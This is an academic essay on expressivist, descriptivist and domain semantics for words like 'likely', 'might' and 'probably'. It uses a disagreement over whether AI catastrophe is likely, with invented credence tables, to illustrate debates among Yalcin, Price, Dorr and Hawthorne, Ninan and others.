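# Expressivist and domain semantics for probability talk, and what people disagree about when they call AI doom likely or unlikely

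## Two readings of "AI catastrophe is likely"

Probability talk includes saying that something is likely, that it probably happened, or that there is a 4% chance of it. Philosophers of language disagree about what speakers are doing when they say such things. On the orthodox view, they are making a factual claim, usually about what somebody's evidence supports. Expressivists think they are expressing a degree of confidence, which is different from making a factual claim about anyone's confidence or evidence. The dispute predates current worries about AI, but it bears on what people disagree about when they call an AI disaster likely or unlikely.

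Ana says, "AI catastrophe is likely." Ben says, "No, it's unlikely." Both are sincere, and by "AI catastrophe", or "doom", both mean AI causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Ana would add that the catastrophe may well not happen, and Ben does not rule it out. So neither has taken a definite side on whether it will happen, which is the most obvious thing for them to disagree about.

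### What Ana and Ben think

In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum describes a proposition as an abstract thing that a declarative sentence can express and that can be true or false. Semanticists often model a proposition more specifically as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is one complete way things could be. On this model, the proposition that an AI catastrophe happens is the set of all worlds in which one happens. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A person's credal state is all of their credences taken together.

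Suppose Ana and Ben have each considered whether a catastrophe will happen and whether AI that is better than human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2030. Call the worlds where such AI arrives before 2030 "early" and all the rest "later", including those where it never arrives. These two questions divide the possible worlds into four groups, and the table gives invented credences for each group.

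| Possibility | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Early, catastrophe | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Early, no catastrophe | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Later, catastrophe | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Later, no catastrophe | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| **Credence in catastrophe, early or later** | **0.60** | **0.08** |

Each column gives a small probability space, which is a set of possibilities (here the four groups of worlds) with a function that assigns probabilities to propositions about them. Ana's credence in catastrophe is the sum of the two rows in which one happens, 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. Ben's is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Real people seldom have credences this tidy, but neither speaker has made a mistake here. The four credences in each column add up to 1, and the probability calculus alone gives no reason to prefer one column to the other.

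In their exchange, "likely" is an epistemic modal, a word like "might", "must" or "probably" that people use to say how things stand given some information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example "Given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow". Epistemic uses of "likely" are easy to confuse with talk of physical chance, and Swanson, in *Probability in Philosophy of Language*, separates the two with a deterministic raffle in which Bob has bought four of the hundred tickets. A friend who knows this but has not heard the result can sensibly say that there is a 4% chance that Bob won. The friend cannot mean the objective chance, which is either 0 or 1 in a deterministic raffle, and is hedging because they don't know whether Bob won. Ana is in much the same position about the future of AI.

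### The descriptive reading

Descriptivism is the view that a probability claim states a fact, for instance about someone's evidence. *Epistemic Modals* (Yalcin 2007) lays out the usual formal version in order to reject it. In this version, the knowledge or evidence that a person or group has in a given world excludes some possible worlds and leaves others open. "It might be raining" is true in the given world if rain falls in at least one of the open worlds. By natural extension, "It is likely to be raining" is true if the evidence makes rain more probable than not. On this account, someone who says "likely" is covertly describing a state of evidence, and the description is true or false in the same way as a description of a table.

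It is not obvious whose evidence the claim is about. Yalcin considers the speaker's own evidence, the pooled knowledge of everyone in the conversation, the knowledge of people nearby who have not joined it, and evidence that is readily available but that nobody has yet taken in. Contextualists hold that the answer depends on the context, so the same words can state different facts when different people say them. Perl (2017), in *Shifty Contextualism About Epistemics*, calls this the orthodox position.

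The simplest answer, that each speaker describes his or her own evidence, makes it hard to explain why Ben's "no" is a natural reply to Ana. On this answer, Ana has said that her evidence makes catastrophe more probable than not, and Ben has said that his makes it less probable than not. They have read different things and talked to different people, so both statements may well be true. Ben's "no" would then be as out of place as "No, I'm not" is in reply to "I'm hungry."

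Swanson raises the same problem for a cruder kind of descriptivism, on which the friend's remark about the raffle is short for "I believe that there's a 4% chance that Bob won." A listener who had watched Bob lose could then sincerely reply "I believe you," since the friend does believe that. By the same reasoning, Ben could accept everything Ana has said and leave his credence in catastrophe at 0.08. The crude version also gets the subject wrong, because the friend was talking about a raffle, not the friend's own mind. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, is convinced by a similar objection that Maher made in 1986 about what credences are. If Amy's credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived were a belief about her own mental state, it would be a belief about the wrong thing.

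Descriptivists can improve on the self-report by saying that Ana and Ben both describe their combined evidence. Then they do conflict, because at most one of them is right. But neither has seen all of the other's evidence, so it is hard to explain why either is entitled to say anything before they share it. Another proposal is that speakers describe evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition regardless of what anyone thinks. Swanson finds this more promising than the self-report, but doubts that ordinary speakers have the access to evidential probabilities that they would need whenever they properly say "likely". Lennertz holds that the objections to the self-report do not refute the evidential-probability view so easily.

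Even if they do not, the original question returns, because support always comes from some body of evidence. If Ana means her evidence and Ben means his, both can be right, even if support is objective. If they mean the same evidence, they have a factual but rather abstract dispute about how strongly it bears on catastrophe. Perl argues that contextualists can answer the problem about disagreement, and that the same answer also solves a second problem. The puzzle is therefore most serious for the simplest kind of descriptivism, though the other kinds still have to address it.

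### The expressive reading

Credal expressivism is the view that a probability claim expresses a feature of the speaker's credal state without stating that the speaker has it. The view depends on the difference between expressing a state of mind and reporting it, which Yalcin explains with an example from Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). When Cleopatra says, "Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's," she expresses a belief but does not say that she has it. In Gibbard's words, "She is talking about the opposing fleets, not about her beliefs."

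If the enemy has more ships, what Cleopatra said is false, however sincerely she believed it. If she had said "I believe that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's", only a fact about Cleopatra could make her statement false. Gibbard used the example in ethics, to make the point that a person can express acceptance of a system of norms without saying that he or she accepts it. Yalcin applies the example to probability.

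Now suppose Cleopatra says, "Antony's fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's." On the expressivist reading, she expresses high credence that it does, but she does not say that her credence is high, just as she did not say before that she had a belief. The only proposition involved is that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's, and she has not asserted it outright.

In the plain case, Cleopatra expresses a belief by asserting something about ships, and whether she was right depends on the ships. In the "probably" case, according to the expressivist, she asserts no further proposition and instead expresses how strongly she leans towards one. Gibbard's example is compatible with this claim but does not prove it on its own. A descriptivist can accept the whole contrast between expressing and reporting and still hold that "probably" adds a fact about evidence, which Cleopatra asserts while expressing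 her belief in it.

Yalcin formalises the idea. In a given context, the sentence about the fleets determines the set of probability spaces in which the proposition that Antony's fleet is larger has a probability above one half. If each space represents an idealised credal state, the sentence picks out a property of credal states, and Cleopatra expresses an aspect of her own state by using a sentence that fits it. "AI catastrophe is likely" picks out the property of giving catastrophe a credence above one half. Ana's state, with a credence of 0.60, has that property, and Ben's, with a credence of 0.08, does not. A state with a credence of 0.95 would have it too, so Ben learns little about Ana from her remark. He learns nothing about when she expects highly capable AI to arrive.

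In Yalcin's view, Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, already partly think this way. To represent someone who believes that it is probably raining, they assign that person a fairly high credence in rain, rather than a credence in some proposition about the person's credences. In "Ana believes that catastrophe is likely", "likely" then works almost as an adverb describing how strongly Ana believes that catastrophe will happen, and her belief is about catastrophe itself.

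This gets the subject matter right and avoids the odd result that Ben agrees with Ana's report about herself, since she has not made one. It does not yet explain his "no". A difference in credal states doesn't by itself amount to disagreement, any more than a difference in appetites does, and on this reading neither speaker has said anything false. The expressivist therefore has to explain why the two states conflict. Expressivists usually look for an explanation in C. L. Stevenson's notion of disagreement in attitude, where attitudes can clash even when beliefs about the facts do not.

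### How the idea developed

By the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers had begun to doubt that every declarative sentence describes something. Swanson recounts J. L. Austin's complaint that philosophers had assumed this for too long. Hamblin's *The Modal "Probably"* (1959) is an early formal study of "probably" from the same period, and a forerunner of the later formal work more than of expressivism. Yalcin credits Hamblin with an impressive early investigation into which mathematical representation of uncertainty suits natural language, and reads Hamblin as leaning towards plausibility measures, which rank propositions without requiring the values to add up as probabilities do.

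The claim about states of mind appears clearly in *The Problem of the Single Case* (Price 1981), a Cambridge doctoral thesis. Theories that identify probability with frequency struggle with one-off events. Price counts as a single case, roughly, anything on which a person could bet, which would include an AI catastrophe. Price asks what state of mind lies behind a sentence such as "It is probable that q", rather than what fact the sentence states. The thesis also asks how that state shows itself in behaviour other than speech, and how the sentence, the state and the behaviour are connected. Someone who is ready to say "It is probable that q" will normally take a course of action that gains as much if q is true as it loses if q is false. A credence above one half has the same effect in Bayesian decision theory. Price concludes that such utterances "stand directly to partial beliefs as assertions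 do to full ones" and are not themselves assertions.

Some of the thesis's main arguments appeared two years later in a journal article, Price's *Does 'Probably' Modify Sense?* (1983). The title relies on Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and force. The sense of a sentence is, roughly, the thought it puts forward, and its force is what the speaker does with that thought, such as asserting it or asking about it. Price takes "probably" to modify force. On this view, Ana puts forward the thought that there will be a catastrophe, but with less than the full backing of an assertion. *The Use of Force in a Theory of Meaning*, an unpublished paper by Price from the same year, discusses a general objection to treating such operators this way. The thesis traces a similar objection to Peter Geach and John Searle and defends the proposal against it.

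The force view has trouble explaining "probably" when it is embedded in a longer sentence, because force is a feature of whole utterances. Eric Swanson regards this as the view's standing weakness. In the 2000s the problem led two doctoral students at MIT, Swanson and Seth Yalcin, to seek a meaning for "probably" that combines with the meanings of other words by general rules but does not describe evidence. Swanson's thesis *Interactions with Context* (2006) gives such a meaning to what Swanson calls the language of subjective uncertainty. Yalcin published an article in 2007, and the thesis *Modality and Inquiry* (2008) incorporates it into a broadly expressivist account of epistemic modals.

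The 2007 article introduced the name "credal expressivism", after the similar view in ethics, but presented the view more tentatively than later discussions might suggest. Yalcin offers it as one of two ways to understand the probabilities in the formal theory. On the other, "content probabilism", the probabilities are part of the information a person has, not a measure of how strongly the person believes it. Yalcin leaves the choice open, but notes that expressivism has difficulty explaining why people use "probably" after verbs for attitudes that do not seem to come in degrees. For example, someone can suppose that catastrophe is likely, but it is unclear what it would be to suppose something to degree 0.6. In Yalcin's *Bayesian Expressivism* (2012), expressivism had become chiefly a thesis about what speakers do with a kind of language, which limits what the words can mean but does not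 settle it.

Yalcin gave up the descriptive reading mainly because of sentences such as "It is not raining and it might be raining", which people cannot make sense of even as a supposition. The Cleopatra example and quarrels like Ana and Ben's were not his main reason.

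## The argument from supposition against the descriptive reading

"It is not raining and it might be raining" sounds like a contradiction, and so does "It is raining and it might not be raining." Yalcin calls sentences of these two forms epistemic contradictions. On their own, they don't seriously threaten descriptivism, because "It is raining and I don't know that it is raining" sounds just as bad but describes a common situation.

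Moore's paradox, named after G. E. Moore, is the puzzle of why "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining" sounds odd even though it could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it. Someone who says the whole sentence therefore presents herself as knowing that it is raining and then denies that she knows. A descriptivist can explain Yalcin's sentences the same way. If "it might not be raining" means roughly "for all I know, it is not raining", then saying "It is raining and it might not be raining" is more or less saying Moore's sentence.

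### "Suppose" and "if"

This explanation works only when somebody asserts the sentence. A person who says "Suppose it is raining" or "If it is raining" does not claim to know that it is. So if epistemic contradictions sound wrong only because of what asserting them implies, they should sound fine after "suppose" and "if". Yalcin found that the Moore sentence does sound fine there, but epistemic contradictions do not.

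| Sentence | On its own | After "suppose" | After "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining and I do not know that it is raining | Odd | Fine | Fine |
| It is raining and it might not be raining | Odd | Odd | Odd |
| It is raining and it probably is not raining | Odd | Odd | Odd |

A speaker can sensibly begin a conditional with "If it is raining and I do not know it" and conclude that there is something he doesn't know. People usually hear a conditional as trivially true when its conclusion only repeats part of its condition. But Yalcin observes that they cannot make sense of "If it is raining and it might not be raining, then it is raining".

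"Likely" and "probably" behave like "might" in suppositions. People can't make sense of the request "Suppose it is not raining and it is likely that it is raining" or "Suppose there will be no AI catastrophe and one is likely." But "Suppose there will be no AI catastrophe and Ana's evidence makes one likely" is easy to follow. It describes a world in which Ana's evidence is misleading. If "one is likely" were just shorthand for a description of Ana's evidence, the last two requests should be equally easy to follow.

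### The dilemma

Let p be the proposition that it is raining. In a fixed conversational context, "not p" and "might p" either can be true together or cannot.

If "it is not raining" and "it might be raining" can be true together, then there is a possible situation in which both are true. Anyone who understands the words should be able to suppose that they are in this situation, but nobody can.

If they cannot, a two-line proof gives an absurd result:

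1. "Not p" and "might p" are never true together.
2. So whenever "might p" is true, "not p" is false, and therefore p is true.

"Might p" would then entail p. People often say that it might be raining and it might not be, and this would entail that it both is and is not raining. If "likely" worked the same way, Ana's remark that an AI catastrophe is likely would entail that one will happen, although she would add that it may well not.

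Line 2 uses classical logic, on which p is true whenever "not p" is false. Yalcin avoids the dilemma by adopting a non-classical account of what follows from what. Schulz (2010) objects that this account fails for reasoning from uncertain premises, and offers a different explanation of the data about "suppose" and "if". Other critics challenge the assumption that the context stays fixed, since a word such as "might" could change meaning between sentences.

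### What the usual descriptive theory predicts

On the usual descriptive theory, "might p" is true if the relevant evidence leaves open some world where p is true. The theory is a form of relational semantics and grew out of Jaakko Hintikka's work on the logic of knowledge in the 1960s. It uses an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the evidence there leaves open.

Ana is in a windowless room in two worlds, Dry and Wet, and her evidence leaves both open. At Dry, "It is not raining" is true, and "It might be raining" is also true because Wet is accessible, so the epistemic contradiction is true there. On the usual account of "suppose", a person supposes something if it is true at every world compatible with what she supposes. Anyone could then suppose the epistemic contradiction by restricting attention to Dry. Given relational semantics and this account of "suppose",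 the sentence should be no harder to suppose than "It is not raining but for all Ana knows it is."

The prediction stays the same if the descriptivist replaces Ana's evidence with everybody's pooled evidence, or with the degree to which that evidence objectively supports rain, because there are still dry worlds in which the evidence points to rain. These changes don't solve the problem, though they may help to explain why Ben can contradict Ana. According to Yalcin, the descriptive theory fails because it lets the relevant evidence vary with the world under consideration. In Yalcin's own theory, "might" depends directly on a body of information, which "suppose" can replace with the information supposed.

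### Lead on Pluto

In another of Yalcin's examples, "might" stands outside any "if" or "suppose". In the story, nobody knows whether there is lead on Pluto or has any evidence about it, and in fact there is none. Is it true or false that there might be lead on Pluto? Yalcin reports a strong inclination to answer "false". If the sentence described anyone's evidence, it would be true, since nobody's evidence rules out lead. Yalcin's explanation is that people judge the sentence against the information they have just received, which includes the fact that there is no lead, and ignore what anybody in the story knows.

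This is weaker evidence than the data about "suppose". It rests on a reported inclination to answer one way, and a reader who answered "true" would not be misusing English. Some "might" claims also sound very much like reports on the state of knowledge. For example, "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" sounds like a research result. Yalcin replies that people in a conversation sometimes try to take for granted just what the relevant experts know, and then judge a "might" claim by whether it fits that knowledge. The reply is reasonable, but it adds to the theory, whereas a descriptivist can read the Cheerios sentence simply as a report of what is known.

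### A descriptive meaning that is contradictory after all

Dorr and Hawthorne give the fullest descriptivist answer in *Embedding Epistemic Modals* (2013). They agree that "suppose it is raining and it might not be" sounds contradictory, and argue that it is contradictory on its most natural reading.

They start from the claim that "might" often depends on facts as well as on evidence. Someone draws a coin from a bucket of normal and double-headed coins and, without looking, says "I'm not sure whether this coin might land tails." If "might" depended only on her evidence, she would have no reason for doubt, because her evidence leaves tails open. She means that the coin might land tails if it is a normal one. The worlds that count must be compatible with what she knows, and the coin in them must be the same type as the one she actually drew.

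Dorr and Hawthorne then argue that a modal can inherit such a restriction from a neighbouring clause. Someone who knows only that one or the other is true can sensibly say "Either Bob is at home or he must be working". Here "he must be working" means that Bob is working in every open world that matches the facts about whether he is at home. The same rule makes epistemic contradictions real contradictions. In "It is raining and it might not be raining", the "might" covers only worlds that agree with the actual world about whether it is raining, so if it is raining, no dry world qualifies. Dorr and Hawthorne apply inheritance to "probably" too, which correctly makes "It is not raining and it is likely that it is raining" a contradiction. In a dry world the only worlds that count are dry, so the probability of rain is zero.

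This answers the dilemma without any change to logic. The restricted "might" conflicts with "not p" and entails p, while the ordinary "might", as in "It might be raining and it might not", does neither. The conclusion of the two-line proof is absurd only if the proof is about the ordinary word. The restriction could also explain why people are inclined to say "false" about Pluto, although Dorr and Hawthorne do not discuss the case. If the worlds that count must match the facts about Pluto, there might not be lead on it.

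But "might" has other readings, and listeners normally prefer one that makes sense. Dorr and Hawthorne therefore have to explain why nobody hears "If it is raining and it might not be" as "If it is raining and I don't know it". They answer that a conditional "If A and B, then C" usually suggests, beyond its literal meaning, that the speaker doesn't know whether A is true or whether B is. If B meant "for all I know, it is not raining", the speaker would be suggesting that she was unsure whether her own knowledge left that possibility open. Listeners seldom expect that, so they turn to the inherited reading.

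They could still take "might" to be about somebody else's knowledge. Dorr and Hawthorne reply that people prefer to name a person or place explicitly when a contrast depends on it. "It's not raining over there but it's raining" is a strange way to say that it is raining here, although "It's raining" on its own usually means that. Similarly, "Fred is not on the bus and he might be" is a poor way to say that Sally doesn't know that Fred is not on the bus.

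They are tempted to treat "Suppose A" as supplying an "if" clause for the sentences that follow, so that the explanation of the conditionals also covers these cases. Grammar gives this some support. "Suppose that Gore were president" is good English, but "He supposes that Gore were president" is not, so the instruction may not simply tell the listener to take up the attitude that "supposes" reports.

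### Where each account struggles

Yalcin's explanation is much simpler, because one rule each for "might", "suppose" and "if" accounts for all the data in the table. Dorr and Hawthorne need inheritance, the assumption that people know what they know, and the preference for explicitness, and they admit they are not confident that they have correctly identified which of these explains what. But they consider it a serious drawback that Yalcin's theory gives up some classical patterns of reasoning, and they give several examples that it does not explain.

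One complication is that word order can matter. "If Jack and Jill might pass and they fail" sounds better than "If Jack and Jill fail and they might pass". Yalcin's semantics for "and" makes the two equivalent. A theory that evaluates the second conjunct in light of the first could separate them, but it would also predict an improvement in "If it might not be raining and it is raining", where there is little or none. Dorr and Hawthorne think neither theory explains the variation well. On their account, inheritance runs more easily from left to right, which would explain the improvement in some cases, though the data may be too uneven to settle much.

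Another example uses "every" instead of "if". A hospital might have a rule that everyone who is HIV-negative but might be HIV-positive has to stay until the results arrive. This is clumsy, but most people will understand it. It would sound much worse for a doctor to say "If Fred is HIV-negative but might be HIV-positive, he has to stay". If the meaning of "might" alone made these combinations contradictory, both sentences should sound equally bad. Yalcin could reply that the rule is about what the hospital knows, and that "might" can sometimes depend on what another person or institution knows.

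Yalcin needs this kind of borrowing anyway. Someone who has no idea which applicants are good can watch Fred mark a list and say that he is ticking each student who "might be worth admitting", meaning as far as Fred knows. Tense has a similar effect, since it makes sense to suppose that an AI catastrophe never happened but was likely at the time. But once Yalcin allows these readings, he has to explain why listeners don't use one to make sense of "Suppose it is raining and it might not be". Dorr and Hawthorne conclude that both sides need to explain why listeners settle on the contradictory reading. If Yalcin may stipulate that it is the default, they may do the same for the inherited reading.

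This weakens Yalcin's argument considerably but not completely. Yalcin's theory derives the oddity from the basic rule for "might" and treats the borrowed readings as exceptions, whereas Dorr and Hawthorne's gives "might" a wide range of ordinary readings, so it needs a combination of conversational pressures to lead nearly every listener to the one that makes no sense.

Some contextualists have tried to explain the problem with a simpler theory, on which an ordinary use of "might" presupposes some body of information that the speaker accepts. After "suppose", the relevant information is normally whatever the listener is supposing. Supposing "it is raining" leaves only worlds where it is raining, but "it might not be raining" requires a world where it isn't. The listener therefore can't suppose both, even though both could be true together. This is close to Yalcin's explanation, but it treats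 "might" as depending on context in the way that "nearby" does.

This account also allows for exceptions when the conversation provides a different body of information. Dorr and Hawthorne give what seems to be an example. A householder is about to shoot an intruder who is holding a realistic gun. He says that if it is not a real gun but might be, he will be guilty only of manslaughter, and his meaning is clear. But the account has difficulty explaining why "nearby" shifts far more freely than "might". "Bob thinks Al is in a nearby bar" can easily mean a bar near Bob or a bar near the speaker. "Bob thinks it might be raining" almost always concerns what Bob's own information leaves open. Contextualists can say that speakers rarely need the other reading, but this claim about conversational habits is hard to test.

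### Objections that do not depend on descriptivism

Not all of Yalcin's critics are descriptivists. Schnieder's *Expressivism concerning epistemic modals* (2010) rejects Yalcin's solution to the puzzle and offers an expressivist one. One complaint is that Yalcin's solution is not general enough. "Suppose it might be raining" sounds odd, though it is not contradictory under Yalcin's rule. The oddity in Yalcin's examples may therefore come from putting "might" after "suppose", and not from a contradiction.

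An embedded "might" isn't always odd, though. Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of someone who says that if John might be in the pub, it is worth going in to check, which is good advice. The two sorts of oddity also differ. Someone told "Suppose it might be raining" may wonder what the point is, but can at least keep the possibility of rain in mind, whereas no one can comply with "Suppose it is raining and it might not be". The contrast Yalcin needs therefore survives, even if some examples with "suppose" are odd for several reasons at once.

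A different objection concerns repeated modals. On Yalcin's theory, "It might be that it might be raining" is equivalent to "It might be raining", and Yalcin suggests that this is why people seldom use the longer sentence. Some philosophers reply that the repetition can make a difference. Suppose a manufacturer has recalled one make of washing machine, and Ben does not know which make he owns. He could reasonably say that his machine might be one that might be defective, but stop short of saying that it might be defective. Yalcin can again appeal to borrowed information, this time the manufacturer's, but this adds another exception to his theory.

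### Is relational semantics to blame?

Ninan (2016), in *Relational semantics and domain semantics for epistemic modals*, points out that Yalcin changed both the rule for "might" and the rule for "suppose". Changing only "might" does not solve the problem. If "suppose" does not change the background information, then "Ana supposes that it is raining and it might not be raining" means only that she supposes rain and that the background information leaves dry weather open, which is coherent. Yalcin gets the right result because, in his semantics, "suppose" also makes "might" range over the supposed worlds.

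Ninan then makes the corresponding change to "suppose" within relational semantics. The verb changes the accessibility relation to one that leads from every world to the same set, the worlds compatible with what Ana supposes in the world where she is doing the supposing. "It is raining" then requires all of these worlds to be wet, and "it might not be raining" requires one of them to be dry. A relation that led from each world to the worlds compatible with what Ana supposes there would fail, since she can suppose that it is raining and also that she is not supposing it, for instance by supposing that she does not exist. Ninan shows that a similar change works for "if".

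The revised relational theory handles these examples as well as Yalcin's does. Ninan thinks Yalcin's theory may be preferable because it is simpler, since a relation that links every world to the same set of worlds does no more than the set itself would. But "might" also has uses that have nothing to do with evidence, as when someone who knows where she was born says that she might have been born in Kansas. Relational semantics could give "might" a single meaning across all these uses.

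Matthew Mandelkern's "Bounded Modality" (2019) also keeps an accessibility relation, but the surrounding words limit the worlds that a modal can reach. *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals* lists this theory among its main competitors. In "It is raining and it might not be raining", the clause about rain confines "might" to wet worlds, so the conjunction can never be true. "It might be raining" on its own has no such limit and does not entail rain. As with inheritance, the two-line proof breaks down because "might" covers different worlds in different surroundings. But Mandelkern builds the limit into the rules of the language, so he doesn't have to explain why listeners choose it. This leaves his theory less room for exceptions such as the householder's remark about the gun.

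Ninan also separates how "might" combines with other words from what people do when they use it in a sentence of their own. A contextualist could accept Yalcin's rules for "might" and "suppose" and add that, outside constructions like "suppose", the context supplies the speaker's evidence or the group's. Yalcin describes a position of this kind and rejects it, partly because of the Pluto case. So even if the supposition data refute the usual relational theory, a descriptivist can still maintain that Ana describes a body of evidence when she says outright that AI catastrophe is likely. The Pluto case bears on that claim more directly than Yalcin's other examples, but intuitions about it are the least secure.

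## Domain semantics: "probably" as a condition on a body of information

On the usual descriptive theory, the world under consideration determines the relevant evidence. On Yalcin's alternative, domain semantics, a sentence is true or false relative to both a possible world and an information state, and neither determines the other.

An information state consists of a set of open worlds, which are the worlds that the information does not exclude, and a function that assigns probabilities to propositions. All of the probability falls on the open worlds. The state need not belong to anyone, but it could represent what Ana believes, what a committee has agreed to take for granted, or what somebody is supposing for the sake of argument.

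Time works similarly. "It is raining" is true at some times and false at others, and "yesterday" shifts the time at which the rest of the sentence is evaluated. Yalcin treats information as another such parameter, which some words depend on and others replace. Yalcin took the idea of using a set of worlds to represent information from John MacFarlane, and added the probabilities and the argument from supposition.

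### The basic clauses

Semanticists state a theory of this kind as a list of clauses, each giving the conditions under which one type of sentence is true. Let w be any world and i any information state.

- "It is raining" is true at w and i if it is raining in w.
- "Not A" is true at w and i if A is not true at w and i.
- "A and B" is true at w and i if A and B are both true at w and i.
- "Might A" is true at w and i if A is true at some open world of i, with i still as the information.
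- "Must A" is true at w and i if A is true at every open world of i, with i still as the information.
- "Probably A" is true at w and i if i gives a probability above one half to the set of worlds where A is true, with i still as the information.

*A Counterexample to Modus Tollens* (Yalcin 2012) treats "likely" and "probably" as synonyms, so the last clause covers both. The threshold of one half is a simplification, because context can change it.

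Yalcin keeps the set of open worlds separate from probability because "might A" can be true even when A has zero probability. A dart thrown at random will land on some exact point of the board, and it might land on any point, but its probability of landing on any given one is zero.

### Why the world drops out

The clause for "It is raining" does not depend on the information state. When A contains no modal, the clauses for "might A", "must A" and "probably A" do not depend on the world w.

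Ana's credal state gives catastrophe a probability of 0.60. Since that is more than one half, "Catastrophe is likely" is true at all of her open worlds, both those where AI kills everyone and those where nothing bad happens. For any given information state, "Catastrophe is likely" is true at every open world or at none, whereas "There will be a catastrophe" can be true at some and false at others.

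An information state accepts a sentence when the sentence is true at every open world in that state. Ana's state accepts neither "There will be a catastrophe" nor "There will be no catastrophe", because it leaves both possibilities open. But it has to accept either "Catastrophe is likely" or "Catastrophe is not likely", as does any other state that gives catastrophe a probability at all. (Ben's word "unlikely" is slightly stronger than "not likely", if it means "probably not". A state that puts catastrophe at exactly one half accepts "not likely" and does not accept "unlikely".)

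This makes precise the claim that a probability judgment states no fact. In the thesis, Yalcin says that a sentence has factualist truth-conditions when its truth depends on the world. Anyone who learns that it is raining can exclude the dry worlds. "Catastrophe is likely" divides information states rather than worlds, with Ana's on one side and Ben's on the other. Someone whose credence in catastrophe rises from 0.40 to 0.60 comes to accept the sentence, and may do so without excluding any worlds.

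"True" is therefore a technical term in these clauses. A probability claim can be true at a world and an information state without describing that world. Whether Ana states a fact when she says "Catastrophe is likely" also depends on something beyond these clauses, namely whether her situation picks out one information state as the relevant one.

### "Suppose" and "believe"

Verbs such as "suppose" do pick out an information state. "Ben supposes that A" is true at a world w if A is true at every world that Ben's suppositions in w leave open, with those suppositions as the information state. The verb therefore both determines which worlds to check and replaces the information state. As Ninan pointed out, Yalcin's explanation of why nobody can suppose an epistemic contradiction depends on this replacement.

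Suppose someone says, "Ben supposes that it is raining and it might not be raining." Let S be the set of worlds that Ben's suppositions leave open.

1. By the clause for "suppose", the whole of "it is raining and it might not be raining" must be true at every world in S, with S as the open worlds.
2. By the clause for "and", "it is raining" must be true at every world in S. So every world in S is wet.
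3. "It might not be raining" must also be true there. So at least one world in S is dry.
4. No world is both wet and dry, so no set with any worlds in it meets both conditions.

An empty set would meet these conditions trivially, but a state that leaves no worlds open is not a way of supposing anything. Ninan excludes it by assuming that "Ben supposes" presupposes at least one open world. The result is the same with "probably". If it is raining in every world in S, the probability that it is not raining is zero, so "it probably is not raining" cannot be true.

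Moore's sentence remains coherent after "suppose" because what a person knows varies from world to world. Every world in the set S can be one where it is raining and the speaker does not know it.

"Believe" works like "suppose", with the subject's beliefs as the new information state. "Ana believes that catastrophe is likely" is true at w if Ana's credal state in w gives catastrophe a probability above one half. Its truth depends on w because w determines what Ana believes. The sentence therefore describes a fact about Ana, even though "Catastrophe is likely" has no factualist truth-conditions by itself.

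### Fido the guard dog

Beliefs about what might be true provide a separate argument for this treatment. In one of Yalcin's examples, a guard dog, Fido, hears a noise downstairs and goes to investigate. When asked why Fido left the room, the owner says, "Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs." The sentence is good English and may well be true.

On the usual relational account, "there might be an intruder" describes what somebody's beliefs or knowledge leave open. In a report about Fido, the natural choice is Fido's own. The owner's remark would then mean that Fido believes that his beliefs leave open the possibility of an intruder. This is a second-order belief, a belief about one's own beliefs, and a dog can presumably be wary of intruders without having any of those. On Yalcin's clause, the remark means only that some of the worlds that Fido's beliefs leave open contain an intruder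 downstairs. (Yalcin later adds that Fido's state must also distinguish worlds with an intruder from worlds without one.)

The relational account causes trouble for people as well as animals, so it isn't enough to reply that we often describe animals loosely. Ana could mistakenly think that her beliefs leave something open when they exclude it. The relational account would then count her as believing that the thing might be so. To avoid this, its defenders have to assume that people never make this mistake, an assumption that domain semantics doesn't need.

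Yalcin also argues from the reasons people give. "Why believe that Bob might be in his office?" seems to be a question about where Bob is, not about what the person answering knows. Yalcin calls this evidence suggestive but perhaps not decisive, because people find it hard to separate questions about the world from questions about their own beliefs about it. The dog example avoids this difficulty because nobody has to consult their own beliefs to judge it.

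Contextualists are still trying to account for belief reports. In *How to Embed an Epistemic Modal*, Silk develops a contextualist account meant to answer three objections, all of which he thinks contextualists have underestimated. The first is that contextualism gets the subject's state of mind wrong, as the Fido example illustrates. The second is that it does not explain why "might" after "believes" has to be tied to the subject of the verb. The third concerns epistemic contradictions in suppositions.

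Replacing the information works for "likely" too. If Fido's state gives a walk a probability of 0.9, then Fido thinks that a walk is likely, even if he has no concept of probability.

### "If"

A conditional also changes the information. "If A, B" is true at an information state i when the nearest state to i that accepts A also accepts B. If A is a plain sentence, we reach that state by removing the open worlds where A is false, then scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion until they add up to 1. Probability theorists call this conditioning on A.

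Ana's state accepts "If AI arrives early, catastrophe is likely", where "early" again means before 2030, and Ben's does not. In Ana's state, the early worlds have a total probability of 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. Removing the later worlds makes the probability of catastrophe 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. In Ben's state, the early worlds total 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and the probability of catastrophe becomes 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.20.

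| Sentence | Ana's state | Ben's state |
|---|---|---|
| There will be a catastrophe | Does not accept | Does not accept |
| There might be a catastrophe | Accepts | Accepts |
| Catastrophe is likely | Accepts (0.60) | Does not accept (0.08) |
| If AI arrives early, catastrophe is likely | Accepts (0.80) | Does not accept (0.20) |
| If AI does not arrive early, catastrophe is likely | Does not accept (0.30) | Does not accept (0.05) |
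| If AI arrives early, there will be a catastrophe | Does not accept | Does not accept |

Ana's overall verdict depends on her expectation that AI will arrive early. If she became certain that it would not, and changed no other belief, she would stop calling catastrophe likely. Ben would call catastrophe unlikely whether AI arrived early or late.

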